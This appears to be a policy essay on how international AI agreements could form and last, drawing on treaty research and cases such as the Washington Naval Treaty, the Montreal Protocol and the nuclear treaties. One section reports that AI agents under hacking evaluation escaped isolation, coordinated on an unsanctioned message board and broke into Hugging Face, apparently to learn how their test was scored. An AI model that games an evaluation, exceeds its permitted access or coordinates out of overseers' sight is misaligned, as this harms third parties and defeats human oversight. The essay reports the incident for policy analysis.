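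Beth Simmons estimated in 2000 that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Von Stein re-estimated the effect at only about 13 points, using a model that allows for causes nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy. Von Stein concluded that the legal commitment has little effect by itself.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can constrain its members even if the governments that join are those already inclined to comply. A government may sign because it intends to comply, then face an unexpected crisis in which breaking its word would damage its reputation. It may also have removed its restrictions before signing because it planned to sign, in which case its earlier good behaviour is partly an effect of the treaty.

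Simmons and Hopkins also found a technical fault in von Stein's model that made its estimates unreliable. They found that correcting for selection alone lowered the effect only from 16 to 13 points, so most of the gap between the two studies came from other statistical choices. They then compared signatories with similar non-signatories and got a result close to the original 27 points. This method cannot rule out unmeasured differences between the two groups, which were von Stein's main concern. But both sides found some effect and disagree only about its size.

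To evaluate an AI agreement, researchers would therefore need a record of what governments did before they joined. If Washington and Beijing began exchanging ten warnings a year through their incident channel, researchers couldn't judge the channel's effect without knowing how many warnings the two governments had previously exchanged through embassies and security agencies.

### Why agreements take different forms

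Governments choose the terms of an agreement as well as whether to join it. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal proposed that states design institutions to fit the problems they face. From this they derived predictions about membership, flexibility and the role of a central body.

| Problem | Design that states should prefer | What it could mean for AI |
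|---|---|---|
| Members are tempted to cheat | Restricted membership and a stronger central body | A limit on frontier training would start with the few states able to break it |
| Members can't see what others are doing | A central body that gathers information | Inspectors, or a shared office for incident reports |
| Nobody knows how conditions will change | Flexible terms | Thresholds that members can revise |
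| There are many members | A stronger central body, but less flexibility, because renegotiation costs more | A broad agreement would be hard to update quickly |

The last two rows conflict for AI, since a rule that changes often is easiest to run in a small group. To get around this, many countries could join a general agreement and let a small technical committee revise the numbers. But a government that values its freedom to bargain may dislike having to accept changes it did not negotiate.

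Koremenos tested the theory in *The Continent of International Law* (2016) on a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. About half had a procedure for settling disputes. As the theory predicts, these procedures were more common where the parties faced serious uncertainty or a strong temptation to break their promises. The random sample is a strength because studies of individual treaties tend to concentrate on famous ones. The sample includes only agreements that governments reached, so it can show how states design agreements but not whether they could have reached one on a harder subject.

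The theory also suggests caution about Poirier and Hoffman's result on oversight. If governments add inspectors mainly where they expect cheating, treaties with inspectors deal with harder problems. A simple comparison with other treaties could then make inspections look useless even if they reduce cheating.

In *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed twenty-one negotiators and other experts, examined ten arms control treaties, and found that verification provisions make a treaty harder to conclude but more effective in the long run. The interviewees also said that agreements limiting only behaviour are easier to reach than those limiting quantities. A ban on some use of AI would therefore be easier to agree on than a cap on chips, though states might discover a violation only after it had happened.

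### How slowly do treaties move?

Moser and Rose's *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* examined 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009 and found that negotiations lasted longer when more countries took part and when the countries came from different regions. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner.

After negotiators agree on a treaty's text, there is often another wait before it enters into force. Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* compares fifty agreements. This wait averaged 4.1 years for the twenty-nine treaties on intellectual property and 3.4 years for the twenty-one others, though half of those others took less than two years.

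The full process can take much longer. A speaker testifying to Canada's parliament dated the first discussions of a treaty on the conventional arms trade to between 2000 and 2002, and the intensive negotiations to 2012 and 2013 (reproduced on openparliament.ca). The Arms Trade Treaty took effect in December 2014, at least twelve years after the first discussions.

The table shows how much less computing power developers would need for the same capability by the end of each of several shorter periods. It uses the estimate that algorithms become six times more efficient each year.

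| Stage | Length | Gain in algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Washington naval conference, opening to signature | Under 3 months | About 1.5 times |
| Median wait for the 21 agreements on other subjects | 1.9 years | About 28 times |
| Council of Europe AI convention, opening for signature to earliest possible start | 2.5 years | About 88 times |
| Average wait for the 29 intellectual-property treaties | 4.1 years | About 1,600 times |

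The rate may not hold for four years, but even half a year at that rate would matter. A treaty that fixed a training limit in its text could be badly out of date before it took effect. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals meant to avoid this. One would have member states meet at least once a year to revise the limit. Researchers cited in the review think revisions might be needed as often as "every couple of months".

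Governments can make political commitments faster than treaties. The United States and China published promises of a dialogue and an incident channel about four months after Bessent's remarks in Beijing. Some of the time a treaty takes is also spent waiting for politics to allow negotiations. Bennett found that experts often spend years before then preparing definitions and verification methods. If experts prepared for an AI agreement in the same way, leaders who suddenly wanted one would have that work to build on.

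### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how quickly rivals can agree when both cost and politics favour a deal. After the First World War Germany's fleet was gone, but the United States, Britain and Japan were planning bigger and more expensive battleships. Britain was deep in debt, many members of the US Congress did not want to pay for the ships, and Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, believed his country could not win an arms race against American industry.

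US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference in November 1921 by offering to scrap thirty large American warships, some still under construction. He also named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty less than three months later.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. New battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than sixteen inches, and the parties would build almost none for ten years. The treaty also capped each country's total aircraft carrier tonnage. Cruisers could not exceed 10,000 tons, but a country could build as many as it liked. The treaty did not limit destroyers or submarines.

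Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American battleship tonnage. American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic telegrams and knew it would settle for 60 percent. In return for Japan accepting this limit, the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. A weaker fleet close to home was worth more to Japan if its rivals had no strong bases nearby. This linkage made an unequal limit acceptable to a country that was still ambitious.

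The parties then stretched or broke the treaty's terms. Downs and colleagues report that the US carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came close to 36,000 tons, although the limit for such ships was 33,000. The US government relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* were each 20 percent larger than announced. Japan also broke its promise not to fortify certain Pacific islands, which was easier because the treaty did not define "naval base" or "fortification".

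Downs and colleagues also list the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, but Japan began building it in November 1937, after the treaty had expired. Even without it, there were enough violations to support their point that demanding agreements create strong temptations to cheat. The historian Robert Kaufman, whom they cite, found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics discouraged a response to those it knew about.

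The competition also moved to ships whose numbers the treaty had not limited. The navies built cruisers as large as the 10,000-ton limit allowed, until Britain, the United States and Japan agreed in London in 1930 to cap cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well.

The Washington Naval Treaty ended because Japan openly withdrew, not because of secret violations. Many Japanese officers had always resented the treaty's ratio, which allowed Japan a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States, and their influence grew after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. Japan's government began to demand parity. When Britain and the United States refused, Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

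Like battleships, large data centres are expensive and take time to build, and few countries can afford many of the most advanced ones. A limit on them could push competition into better algorithms or smaller facilities, as the naval treaty pushed it into cruisers. But data centres earn money, so the pressure to cut costs that helped Hughes is much weaker for AI. Japan's withdrawal suggests that even if China accepted second place in AI as part of a good bargain, a later Chinese government might refuse it.

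### Have great powers ever given up a weapon they could not replace?

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. For powerful technologies with military uses, they see a strong precedent for only one multilateral approach, non-proliferation combined with rules on use, which lets the leading powers keep the technology.

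Bennett's report offers some independent support. All ten treaties it examined in detail controlled weapons or activities with limited military use compared with the alternatives. Even the deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear arsenals left each side with enough warheads to deter the other.

The naval treaty is a partial exception. It limited the number, size and guns of battleships, the weapons that admirals valued most. But each country kept a battle fleet and could put money into cruisers, submarines and aircraft instead.

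**Chemical weapons** fit the claim well. Bennett notes that they contaminate the battlefield and endanger the army that uses them, so modern forces usually have better options. Even so, governments accepted surprisingly strict terms in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993. Many countries had to destroy existing stocks by a deadline, and an international body inspects sites even though many of the ingredients have civilian uses. Bennett's interviewees called the treaty's existence "nothing short of a miracle". Several powerful countries had pushed for it at an unusually cooperative moment, and it built on a 1925 ban on the weapons' use.

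**Biological weapons** are closer to AI because the same laboratories and skills serve both medicine and war. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, when the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The 1972 convention then banned development, but it has no inspection system. The American decision fits the claim, and the secret Soviet programme shows what can happen when one party still thinks a banned weapon is useful. Updating the convention is also difficult. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that members could clarify that the convention already requires companies to screen orders for synthetic genetic material, but that consensus even on this would probably be hard to reach today.

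**Missile defence** is the hardest case for Emery-Xu and colleagues. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted a limit of two sites, later reduced to one, with a hundred interceptors per site. They also agreed not to develop systems based at sea, in the air or in space. No other weapon could shoot down an incoming missile, so in that narrow sense the technology had no substitute.

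However, the interceptors of the time were unreliable, and both countries already protected themselves by threatening to retaliate. The treaty fits the claim if deterrence counts as a substitute for defence. Otherwise it is a counterexample, though the technology it restricted was perhaps not yet powerful. The restraint lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and a limited defence against smaller arsenals looked more useful.

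The claim therefore fits these cases, but the evidence for it is limited because there have been few powerful military technologies and "ready substitute" is a flexible term. Once a country has given up a weapon, it is easy to say that it must have been able to manage without it. Bennett's sample favours treaties that many states joined and kept, so it can't show whether negotiators failed more often when a weapon was indispensable.

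Frontier AI as a whole resembles none of the three. Emery-Xu and colleagues say nuclear weapons transformed warfare but little else, whereas they expect advanced AI to transform many sectors deeply. No other technology offers governments the same range of military and commercial benefits. A general ban would require governments to give up far more than the Chemical Weapons Convention did, and AI is already much more useful than missile defence was in 1972.

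Some uses of AI would be easier to restrict than others. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount how researchers at a small American drug company used AI to find 40,000 potential toxins within a few hours. The United States and China have little military need for this ability, and both have reason to fear others having it. An agreement to keep it out of public models would resemble the bans on chemical and biological weapons. Governments would find it much harder to give up using AI to find flaws in an enemy's software, because they use cyberattacks and depend on keeping their methods secret. AI that could locate hidden nuclear forces is more like missile defence because it could also weaken deterrence. The 1972 treaty suggests that the two sides should restrict such a system before either is confident that it works.

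A cap on the most capable models could also leave governments with a partial substitute, because they could keep using the models they already have. Going without more capable ones might be tolerable for most civilian work, but not for a government that expects the next model to bring a decisive military advantage.

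## How could a wider agreement come about?

Governments rarely give up something as useful as frontier AI unless they all want to at the same time, and most don't want to today. People who still expect a wide agreement disagree about how it could begin. Governments could write a treaty before anything goes badly wrong, or make narrower deals afterward. The United States and China could agree first and then bring in others, or a group of countries could start without one or both of them.

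### A treaty made in advance

The best argument for acting early is that a bad enough AI accident might leave no second chance. Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty, whose strictest duty would apply only if tests revealed a danger. Government safety institutes would set a threshold of computing power. Developers training models above it would have to let public auditors examine the models' inner workings at intervals during training, and accredited private firms would check the developers' security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the government would have to make the developer pause.

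A pause that takes effect only at an agreed threshold is easier to sign than a ban, because governments don't first have to agree on how dangerous AI is. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated can expect the pause never to come, and a worried government can expect it to come in time. They do have to agree on the threshold, and the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed put it anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

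The tests that would trigger a pause are the weak point. Britain's institute has acknowledged that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer questions about biology and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with a model's help. Other researchers would require developers to prove that their models are safe. The choice matters most when results are unclear, because development would then continue under Righetti's approach and stop under the other.

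Foreign safety institutes might not get full access to sensitive models, so each institute would probably test its own country's models and accept the others' results. The US government would then have to pause an American company while relying on Chinese officials to be equally strict at home. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty needs both countries, but when they wrote in 2025, China had no official safety institute, only five organisations that together did similar work.

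Leicht thinks timing would defeat any such treaty, however well designed. His example is the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law on a marginal subject. Once the public took an interest in AI, politicians began to treat the act as economic and security policy. Ministers and heads of government took over from technical advisers, saw little reason to respect the compromises those advisers had reached, and nearly let the act fail. He expects the same to happen in negotiations over a global treaty each time another government realizes what AI can do.

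Leicht also cites an American plan to sort countries into three tiers for chip imports. He thinks India and the EU hardly reacted, when they should have bargained hard over their places, because their diplomats did not yet understand how much chips mattered. That evidence is now dated, since governments compete openly for American chips and so are at least more aware of AI's importance than Leicht found them. Serious negotiation is possible now that governments are more aware, but each also has more to protect.

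Scholefield and colleagues agree with him that people may respond only to concrete harm, and they want companies to report AI incidents partly so that the public and governments notice the harm. A treaty text could therefore be useful even if nobody signs it now, because leaders who suddenly want one would have something to start from.

### Narrow deals after a shock

Leicht's alternative is to prepare for the moments when governments have to act. He lists four that could produce a deal:

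- terrorists or criminals use AI for a pathogen or a major cyberattack;
- a rogue state or group acquires a dangerous system that the main powers already have;
- an arms race becomes too expensive for the countries leading it;
- economic disruption drives large numbers of people across borders.

In each case, leaders would probably meet at short notice and look for a quick fix to one problem. Leicht wants experts to have short proposals ready, with clauses that leaders can adopt separately. He admits that rushed diplomacy can go badly. At Versailles in 1919, leaders under political pressure to punish Germany set aside expert advice, and the resulting treaty helped to destabilise Europe.

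The fullest study of this approach is *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House. It compares the responses to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic. It concludes that a crisis leads to effective rules when people see it as a shared problem and accept someone's authority to act, when suitable institutions already exist, and when the main players have reasons to keep the reforms afterwards.

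The financial crisis met these conditions best. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, experts understood how the trouble spread, and central banks and finance ministries already existed. Governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, but it led only to stronger national cyber agencies and clearer norms about what states should not do. Wilkinson and colleagues infer that broad rules are most likely after a crisis that hurts all the major powers equally.

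The Chernobyl disaster is an even closer precedent for reporting AI incidents. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors detected the radiation. Within five months, governments adopted a convention that requires states to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. They moved so fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gave them a place to negotiate and had published guidelines on reporting such accidents the year before.

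If governments rely on a crisis to bring about an agreement, they have to wait for people to get hurt, and a sufficiently powerful system might do harm that nobody could reverse. The historical evidence is also selective, because people who study what crises achieved tend to choose ones that achieved something. An AI crisis could easily hit one country and look like another's fault. If an American model broke into Chinese banks, Beijing might suspect an attack and retaliate.

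### What the missile crisis produced

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the classic case of rivals cooperating after a scare. During the crisis, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach President Kennedy, and Khrushchev announced his final decision over the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a teleprinter hotline between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

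The crisis helped bring about the hotline by exposing the problem that the hotline solved. But Americans had proposed a direct line before the crisis, which mainly added urgency.

Its effect on the test ban is harder to establish. Negotiations had begun in 1958, and the United States and Britain had proposed a partial ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis. Public fear of radioactive fallout had been growing for years. Both sides had just carried out large series of tests, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him another reason to improve relations with Washington. Still, the crisis probably made the stalled negotiations more urgent. The best evidence for a causal link is a letter Kennedy sent Khrushchev on the day the crisis ended, in which he named a test ban among the priorities for their next talks.

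The treaty was also narrow. The two sides could not agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would need, so they left underground tests out. The United States conducted more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. The crisis also strengthened the case in Moscow for more missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had roughly matched the American long-range missile force. The same shock can therefore encourage restraint in one area and an arms race in another.

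### Did the 2026 break-in lead to the incident channel?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the attack and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

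Public concern about AI surged in September. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) links the Washington summit to news reports of agents escaping from secure environments and to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. Hyams sits on the board of a group that campaigns for AI guardrails. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also attributes AI's place at the top of the summit agenda to worries about catastrophe. The two governments promised their incident channel less than two weeks after the Atlantic Council piece appeared.

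The order of events fits Leicht's prediction, but it does not prove that the break-in caused the channel. The strongest evidence for a link is that the subject of the talks changed. In May, the two sides discussed stopping criminals and other non-state actors from misusing models. By September, they wanted to warn each other about incidents, which could include a company's own agents getting out of control. The July attack is the kind of event that would make such warnings seem useful.

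But the talks on guardrails had begun two months before the attack, soon after new models had shown how good AI had become at finding security flaws. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) records that the heads of AI companies were also pressing for caution in September. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that Trump had repeatedly dismissed the danger. Drafts from before July, or accounts from the negotiators, could show whether officials were already planning the channel.

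The break-in probably helped, but it was a weak shock by the standards of Wilkinson and colleagues. The known victim was a US-based company, so China had less at stake, and the two leaders described the danger differently. Part of the response was domestic. California sued OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). This fits Leicht's view that the United States can deal with most AI problems at home if it wants to.

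So far, the AI channel is narrow and perhaps reactive. It would be transactional in Leicht's sense only if one side had made a concession to get it, and neither visibly did. The channel still has no published procedures, whereas the 1963 hotline agreement specified the cable route and the equipment at each end.

### Why states stay out of good agreements

A deal between two governments becomes a wider agreement only if other states choose to join, and often they do not. The economist Scott Barrett explained why in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Since membership is voluntary, an agreement lasts only if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

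Suppose ten equal states could each restrain their AI developers. A state that does so loses 5 units of value but makes the world safer, which is worth 2 units to every state, including itself.

| States that restrain | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each other state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 | No other states |

Three states are the smallest group that gains from cooperating. If one of them left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop. The state that left would then get a payoff of 0 instead of 1, so it does better to stay.

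A fourth member gets 3 if it stays and 6 if it leaves, because the remaining three still gain from restraint and will probably continue. The three could threaten to end the agreement if it leaves, but the threat is hard to believe because they would give up their own gains. The agreement therefore stops growing at three members, and the ten states together get 45 instead of the 150 they would get if all of them restrained their developers.

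Barrett's more discouraging result is that large agreements tend to form where they achieve least. If each state's restraint gave every state a benefit of only 0.6, members would gain only once there were nine of them, so nine would join. But even if all ten joined, each state would gain just 1.

The example changes a great deal when two states hold most of the capability. Suppose restraint by the United States or China gives every state 9, while the country that restrains itself loses 12. Restraint by any of the other eight gives every state only 0.25, and the state that restrains itself loses 1. If only one of the two leading states restrained itself, it would get −3, but if both did, each would get 6. Neither could count on the other to continue alone, so both have a reason to stay. Together they supply 18 of the 20 that each state could gain from restraint by all ten.

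Two members can now achieve almost everything the agreement could, so it matters much less if others stay out. But the agreement needs both leading states. If China refused and the other nine states all restrained themselves, the United States would get 11 in benefits at a cost of 12, so it would not take part either. The difficulty shifts from persuading many small states to getting two large ones to agree, and those two face all the temptation and distrust of the two-state game.

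These numbers are based on the assumption that the danger falls in proportion to the number of states that restrain themselves. In a later book, *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett distinguishes such problems from "weakest link" problems, where the least careful state determines the result for everyone. Smallpox, for example, could have spread again from one country that failed to eradicate it. If any country's superintelligence could kill everyone, AI would be a weakest-link problem too, and the small states would matter again as soon as one of them could build a superintelligence.

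### Two powers first, others later

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards human extinction as a likely result of building superintelligence with current methods, have drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Their agreement would therefore start with these two countries and then spread to as many others as possible.

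The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's executive council, which would act only when all its members agreed. Each could veto decisions of the treaty's technical body. Other countries could suggest amendments, but only the council could adopt them. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Within 120 days, members would have to move any group of more than sixteen top-end chips (by 2025 standards) into a data centre that inspectors could visit.

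The agreement would go well beyond freezing AI at its current level. The ban would apply even to new models smaller than many that companies had trained by 2025, though people could keep using existing ones. Members would also restrict research on better algorithms, and could sabotage or even bomb a project that threatened to produce superintelligence. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips.

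The best argument for this design is that it matches the distribution of power. Two governments can revise a threshold faster than a hundred can, and together they have enough influence to bring in most other countries. The main objection is that neither government wants it, as Scher and colleagues admit. The United States would give up its lead, and each would have to let its rival's inspectors into its most valuable data centres.

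Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual path. The two leaders would first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, and announce large training runs in advance. Limits and inspections would come later. The promised incident channel resembles an early part of this plan, but a channel doesn't itself make inspections more acceptable, and two governments could use one for decades without agreeing on any limit.

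The nuclear treaties of the 1960s show how two powers can bring other countries into an agreement, and how long it takes. The 1963 test ban was open to all countries, and more than a hundred joined. France and China refused, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but they disagreed for years about American plans to share control of some weapons with NATO allies, including West Germany. After the United States dropped those plans, the two governments presented identical drafts of a Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968.

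Countries without nuclear weapons got the draft Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty changed to include stronger promises of access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. Scher and colleagues count 191 parties to the treaty today. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea left it to build its own.

The test ban made the Non-Proliferation Treaty easier to reach by showing that the two rivals could conclude a treaty, but it did not settle their dispute over NATO. Both treaties also required much less of the leading powers than a halt to frontier AI would. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their weapons, and the IAEA mainly inspected countries that had none. The two powers could monitor the test ban from a distance. An AI treaty that copied this model would let the United States and China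 keep building frontier models while other countries promised not to. Both might like that, but it would not slow the race between them.

### A coalition without the leaders

Countries that cannot persuade the United States and China could go ahead without them. Turbov (2026) argues in *Beyond the AI arms race* that this is already partly happening, as international forums begin to apply AI to common problems in similar ways without demanding uniform rules. This helps countries that want to use AI well, but it does not limit what American and Chinese companies build.

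A coalition's main leverage is access to its own markets. The EU's AI Act already bans the sale in the EU of AI systems that break its rules. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others to extend this idea. An international body would certify countries that enforce common safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If enough large markets took part, companies elsewhere would have a commercial reason to want their governments to join.

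The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines offers some encouragement. Its supporters gave up on a forum that worked by consensus and negotiated their own text in about a year. More than 160 countries eventually joined, although the United States, Russia and China did not. States frustrated by the talks on autonomous weapons could also negotiate a treaty of their own. The landmine treaty made the weapons less acceptable and reduced their use, but it did not stop Russia from laying huge numbers of them in Ukraine.

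A limit on frontier training would fare much worse. In the example with two leaders, if all eight other states held back, each state would get only 2 of the possible 20. The coalition would also depend on the countries it was trying to influence. Leicht says American pressure has had some success in obstructing the EU's AI Act, and Wilkinson and colleagues list fear of an American backlash among the reasons the EU has shifted from safety towards competitiveness. A coalition could therefore set rules for products sold to its citizens, and perhaps for weapons its own armies use, but not for how far AI develops.

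Bringing only one of the leading AI powers into an agreement helps with some subjects but not others. The United States and its allies could require incident reports from every data centre they supply, whatever China did. They would be much less willing to stop training frontier models while Chinese companies continued.

### Could chips do what the ozone treaty's trade rules did?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 overcame the problem in Barrett's model better than almost any other treaty. It limited CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. It could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world CFC consumption, so no country risked making the cuts alone.

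Members then made it costly to stay out. They stopped importing CFCs from non-members and later stopped selling to them. They also agreed to restrict imports of products that contained the chemicals. This threatened countries that exported cars and refrigerators, such as South Korea, which joined in 1992. China and India held out for help with the cost. In 1990 the members created a fund for developing countries, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

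In the example with ten equal states, the fourth state gains 3 by staying out. If it joined, the first three would gain 2 each, so they could pay it a little more than 3 and still be better off. But each of them would then do even better by leaving and letting the others pay. A trade restriction that costs every non-member more than 3 avoids this problem because it deters existing members from leaving as well as persuading new ones to join.

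The ozone treaty had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would bring the United States benefits worth about sixty-five times the costs, even if no other country made cuts. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, was already developing substitutes. No government has a comparable reason to restrain frontier AI unilaterally.

Access to chips and models could still attract smaller states to an agreement that the United States and China had already made. In the example with two leaders, a small state gains only 0.75 by staying out, so it would join if the access it kept were worth even slightly more. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement includes this incentive by allowing only members to own or operate large groups of AI chips. If both leaders were members, an excluded country would have almost no other source of advanced chips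 or the best new models. If only the United States took part, that country could download a Chinese model a few months behind the frontier.

Chips are much less useful for bringing China itself into an agreement. The United States already refuses to sell China its best chips, so it has little left to withhold, and offering more chips would help China compete in the AI race.

Withholding chips from countries outside the agreement would be expensive for the seller too. Chip exports bring in enormous sums, whereas non-members' CFC purchases were a small market, so a government that likes quick deals would be tempted to sell. Supplying members is also risky, because they could use the chips for purposes the agreement doesn't allow. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI supplier could reduce that risk by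 giving members remote access to models and computing power instead of shipping chips.

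## What makes an agreement last when governments and power change?

A country that joins an AI agreement to get chips has little reason to stay once it can make its own. Yet some institutions have outlived both the bargains and the balance of power that produced them. When American economic dominance declined in the 1970s, cooperation on trade and money weakened but did not collapse. A popular theory had predicted that cooperation would decline with American dominance, and *After Hegemony* (Keohane, 1984) set out to explain why it survived.

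### Why institutions can outlive their founders

Keohane wrote about "regimes", the rules and organisations that govern an issue such as trade. A working regime makes bargaining easier because members already have a place to meet, a staff and agreed principles. Members also learn more about each other. Keohane compares a wary government to the buyer of a used car, who offers less because only the seller knows the car's faults. Because a regime sets a standard of conduct, a government that breaks the rules damages its reputation and finds its next agreement harder to reach.

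On this reasoning, secrecy hurts China, since foreign officials who cannot see how Beijing makes decisions will discount its promises. But Keohane notes that contradictory messages can make an open government look unable to carry out its agreements, and the differences between the US Treasury and Commerce Department over chips may give Beijing that impression of the United States.

Keohane concluded that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. Suppose an office for AI incident reports costs each member 10 to negotiate and set up, then 1 a year to run, and brings each member benefits of 3 a year. A government that looks only three years ahead would expect to gain 6 after running costs, which is less than the setup cost of 10, so it would refuse to join. But if an earlier government had already paid the setup cost, the same government would gain 2 a year by staying. Transactional governments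 are therefore likely to be better at keeping institutions than at founding them.

Keohane also identified a limit to this argument. A self-interested government would drop a stand-alone regime as soon as an alternative served its interests better. It holds back because it belongs to many other regimes, where its partners can retaliate. For example, a government may want quotas on imported nuts and bolts, but it also wants foreign markets for its semiconductors. A transactional government, which judges each deal separately, may ignore this risk until its partners retaliate. The US–China incident channel is especially vulnerable because it has no known staff to defend it and no other agreement visibly depends on it.

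### How often do states leave, and how do organisations die?

States rarely leave international organisations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries, with no upward trend. About half of the states that left later returned, and governments carried out only about 10 percent of their threats to leave.

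A state is more likely to leave an agreement when its preferences have moved away from those of the other members, or when its relative power is declining and it expects to have less influence later. Populism and nationalism do not consistently predict withdrawal. States often use withdrawal to bargain. In 2018, for example, Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail. The United States won lower costs, and Trump dropped the threat before the withdrawal took effect. A transactional government can thus stay in a rule-based body if the body can give it something.

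International organisations cease to exist more often than theories of persistence imply. *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2021) examined 561 organisations that states created between 1815 and 2006, of which 216 had ceased to exist by 2016. Outside shocks such as wars were a leading immediate cause. New organisations, those with few members and those without a central structure were the most vulnerable. The risk fell sharply over an organisation's first thirty years and levelled off at around year fifty. Security organisations were more than twice as likely as technical ones to cease to exist.

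Small size may not itself cause organisations to shut down, since those that work well also attract members. The pattern is still discouraging for AI bodies, which are all young. It is more encouraging for those that do technical work, such as setting standards, than for any that might police a military balance.

International organisations seldom die because a member leaves. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, studied 532 organisations, of which 136 had died by 2014. (The share that died is lower than Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's partly because they do not count an organisation as dead if another replaced or absorbed it.) Only 7 percent of the deaths came after any member had withdrawn.

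It did matter who left. In their model, the exit of a founding member made an organisation about five times as likely to die in the following year, although the margin of error runs from 1.4 to 20 times. The exit of an economically powerful member seemed to help an organisation survive, but the estimate is so extreme that probably no organisation in the sample died in the year after such an exit. Only 0.7 percent of organisations die each year, so even if exits had no effect, we would expect less than one death after the 100 exits in the data. The safer conclusion is that organisations usually survive the loss of a powerful member.

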